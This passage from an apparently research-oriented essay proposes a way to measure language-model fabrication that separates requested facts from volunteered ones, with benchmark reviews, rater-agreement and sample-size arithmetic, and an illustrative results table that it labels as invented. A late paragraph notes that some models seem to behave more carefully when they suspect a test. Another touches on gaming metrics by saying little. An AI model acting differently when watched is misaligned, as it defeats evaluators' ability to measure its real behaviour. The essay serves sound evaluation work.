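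| | 8B, old | 8B, new | 70B, old | 70B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions answered wrongly | 71.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Declined to describe invented businesses, events and products | 27.0% | 87.1% | 61.5% | 87.9% |
| Declined to describe recombined names | 18.5% | 38.2% | 15.7% | 29.0% |
| Supported claims in long texts | 25.5% | 33.2% | 31.1% | 35.9% |
| Long requests declined | 1.9% | 27.1% | 5.2% | 10.6% |

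The new models became much better at declining questions about invented things, but not at avoiding wrong answers about real things. Both failures are provoked fabrication, so even a complete test of provoked fabrication needs more than one type of question. The smaller model's long texts also improved, though perhaps partly because it declined over a quarter of the requests.

### Google's FACTS suite

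*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores models by their average accuracy on four tests: questions about images, short questions from memory, questions that call for a web search, and long answers based on a document. Gemini 3 Pro led the 15 models in the December report with 68.8%. In March 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place with 67.71%. This is lower than the top score in December, so the test or its grading may have changed. Both models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

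None of the four tests checks long texts written from memory. The document test covers volunteered details, because one unsupported claim gets the whole response marked inaccurate, but it doesn't measure how many such claims a response contains. An average also hides large differences between settings. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth on questions from memory and fourteenth on documents, and the rank correlation between these two tests is only about 0.3.

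The image test comes closer to separating requested from volunteered claims. People list the relevant facts about each image and mark as essential those that a satisfactory answer needs. One prompt asked for an elaborate description of a mural of letters. The model covered all four essential facts, but its response failed because it described the artist's name as white and on the mural, when the name is in black below the mural. However, these labels apply to facts that people listed in advance, so to classify an invented fact, someone has to label the model's own claims.

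### One pool of facts in four conditions

The design that follows is a proposal, so it has no results yet, though researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

The evaluator chooses 100 real subjects, half well known and half obscure, and records five sourced facts about each. The evaluator then tests the model on each subject under four conditions. The first three can run in any order, as long as every prompt starts a new session.

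| Condition | Example of a neutral prompt |
|---|---|
| Asked alone | "Who designed Tarnholt's town hall?" |
| Asked within a larger task | "Write a short history of Tarnholt. Include who designed the town hall," followed by the other four facts |
| Left open | "Write a short history of Tarnholt." |
| Put back as a question | "Who was mayor of Tarnholt in 1921?", if the open history named one |

The first two conditions request the same facts, so a difference between them shows the effect of the longer task. The five facts should come in random order to avoid the ambiguity in ul Islam and colleagues' results. If the task includes documents, their length should stay the same, because most models in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) fabricated more when the input was longer.

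A model that writes freely can keep to facts it knows well. When comparing requested facts with volunteered ones, the evaluator should therefore also run the comparison using only those of the five facts that the model mentioned in the open history.

The open condition should include some tasks that need no new facts, such as making the Tarnholt library notice friendlier. Evaluators can then check the claims in the rewrite against the original notice to see which are supported.

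An evaluator can fill the four cells for volunteered facts by asking the model about its own claims and checking both the original claim and the later answer. Each claim needs two questions, such as "When did Edwin Crale become mayor of Tarnholt?" and "Was Edwin Crale ever mayor of Tarnholt?", because the wording can affect how often models fabricate. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models fabricated in 33.4% of cases when asked what an invented concept meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The evaluator should ask about equal numbers of true and false claims, because otherwise a model that denied everything would seem to recognise all its errors.

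The whole procedure has three arms:

- **Neutral:** the prompts in the table. Only this arm measures ordinary spontaneous fabrication.
- **Demand for detail:** the same prompts plus a request for as many specific details as possible. The extra details need a separate column in the results.
- **Forced answer:** the model can't reply that it doesn't know, as in Usman's forms with required fields. This arm has no open condition, because a required field for a mayor's name is a request for a mayor.

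| Part of the design | Who has tried something similar | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Several settings in one suite | Bang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues | The same facts in every setting |
| A fact asked alone and in a longer text | ul Islam and colleagues, Yang and colleagues | Texts for which nobody requested the fact |
| Claims put back as questions | Zhang and colleagues, Fan and colleagues | True and false claims, with both the claim and the answer checked |
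| Forced answers | Usman | The same facts requested within a larger task |
| Separating kinds of facts | Cheng and colleagues, for facts listed in advance | A label for every claim the model makes |

### Labelling the claims

Two raters independently label each claim as "asked for" or "not asked for" by removing it and checking what remains. They shouldn't know whether the claim is true, since people may be reluctant to say that a user asked for something false.

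The evaluator should report how often the raters agree, along with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa alone could make good labels look poor in open histories, where almost every claim is volunteered. Suppose the raters agree on 90% of claims and each marks 30% as asked for. They would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% by chance, so kappa is 0.32 ÷ 0.42 = 0.76. If each rater instead marks only 5% as asked for and they agree on 95%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa falls to 0.47.

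Deciding whether a claim is true is a separate step, and a careless instruction can make it unreliable. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers to factual questions as hallucinated or not. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then gave the answers to several judge models. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the first person had considered correct when it was told to treat anything missing from the short reference answer as a hallucination, but only 76 when it was told to count only contradictions and false claims.

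The first kind of instruction would be especially damaging here because reference answers usually omit the true details a model volunteers, so nearly all volunteered detail would look like fabrication. A judge also needs separate categories for omissions and refusals. In *MAM-AI* (2026), an evaluation of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, one judge model labelled both as hallucinations. The project replaced it with a procedure that counts only contradictions and unsupported additions.

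### What to report

A single score would hide differences that this design can detect, so the table lists several measures for the neutral arm. It shows made-up results for two models that each answered 500 questions and wrote 100 histories in each of the two longer conditions.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined when asked alone | 40/500 = 8% | 25/500 = 5% |
| False answers when asked alone, of those given | 46/460 = 10% | 95/475 = 20% |
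| False claims among facts requested in the larger task | 54/450 = 12% | 99/450 = 22% |
| Open requests declined | 0/100 | 0/100 |
| Volunteered claims per open history | 30 | 10 |
| False claims among those volunteered | 150/3,000 = 5% | 30/1,000 = 3% |
| Recorded facts missing from the open histories | 200/500 = 40% | 375/500 = 75% |
| Volunteered falsehoods rejected when questioned | 90/150 = 60% | 6/30 = 20% |
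| True volunteered claims rejected when questioned | 15/150 = 10% | 3/30 = 10% |

Model B gives false answers twice as often as Model A when asked, but its histories contain an average of 0.3 volunteered falsehoods, compared with 1.5 for Model A's. Model A is the better choice for quick answers, though B might be better for a short text with few errors. Model A also rejects most of its own falsehoods when questioned, so checking drafts with separate questions would probably help it more than B.

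A model can reject a claim by giving a different answer or by saying that it doesn't know. Evaluations should count these responses separately, because only a correct answer shows that the model had the fact.

### How much information 3,000 claims contain

Model A's histories contain 3,000 volunteered claims, but claims in the same history tend to be right or wrong together, since some subjects are harder than others. The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures this. It is 0 if claims in the same reply are no more alike than claims in different replies, and 1 if all claims in a reply are right or all are wrong. With *m* claims per reply,

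effective number of claims = total claims ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If *r* is 0.1, this gives 3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 3,000 ÷ 3.9, or about 770. Model A's 5% rate of false claims then has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for 3,000 independent claims.

| Replies | Claims checked per reply | Total checked | Effective number if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |
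| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 769 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 870 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 |

Adding replies helps far more than checking more claims in each one. With 100 replies and this correlation, even checking every claim would give no more information than 1,000 independent claims.

The correlation also affects comparisons between models. The spontaneous rates of 5% and 3% in the example differ by 2 points. If all the claims were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.3 points, and model A would seem clearly worse. With an *r* of 0.1 for both models, the margin is about 2.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

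The value 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot study should estimate the actual value for each model. It would be about 0.05 in the earlier example of a model that wrote a fifth of its texts on obscure subjects. To compare conditions, the evaluator can draw 100 subjects at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between conditions from all the claims about the subjects drawn. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies by chance. Drawing whole subjects keeps related claims together, including those from different conditions.

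### Objections

The design requires about 500 histories per model, 200 in the open condition and 300 in the larger task. Checking them with SAFE, at 49 cents per history, would cost about $245. Paying human reviewers $4 per history, as Min and colleagues did, would cost about $2,000. That is expensive for a comparison of dozens of models, but not for a developer preparing a release. Sampling claims would reduce the cost. Checking 10 claims instead of 30 in each of 100 histories takes a third of the work and keeps about two-thirds of the information. Each rater would need about three hours to label whether each of those 1,000 claims was asked for, at ten seconds per claim.

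*Disputed labels.* When raters disagree about whether the user asked for a claim, such as a town's founding date, the evaluator can calculate the results both ways. Suppose the raters agree that a model volunteered 1,800 claims, 90 of them false, and that the user asked for 900, 63 of them false. They disagree about another 300, of which 30 are false. Counting the disputed claims as volunteered gives a spontaneous rate of 5.7% and a provoked rate of 7.0%. Counting them as requested gives 5.0% and 7.8%. The provoked rate is higher either way. If the order had changed, the evaluator couldn't say which rate was higher.

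A model that suspects it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes seems to, may be more careful than usual. Evaluators can make their prompts look more like ordinary use by asking the model to make a library notice friendlier, for example, rather than giving it a list of obscure trivia questions. They can also adapt requests from real conversations, replacing personal names rather than deleting them, since deletions could cause false alarms. They should report results both with and without the replies whose reasoning mentions a test. These steps would not catch a model that suspects a test without mentioning it.

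Developers may train on published tests, so evaluators can keep a set of subjects private. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 FACTS examples but left another set with Kaggle, a data-science competition platform that runs the evaluations. HalluLens instead generates new questions each time it is run.

Precision alone can reward very short responses, as *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) points out. Cheng and colleagues disqualify answers that avoid the request, such as a summary saying only that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. *VeriFact* (2025) measures how many facts from a reference list a response covers. The proposed design uses the number of claims and the share of missing facts to identify models that score well by saying little.

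But if developers trained models to reduce omissions, the models might start volunteering doubtful details again. A short history also doesn't need every fact on an evaluator's list. Reporting omissions separately, instead of subtracting them from a total, lets readers decide how much a missing fact matters. The library notice ideally contains no volunteered facts.
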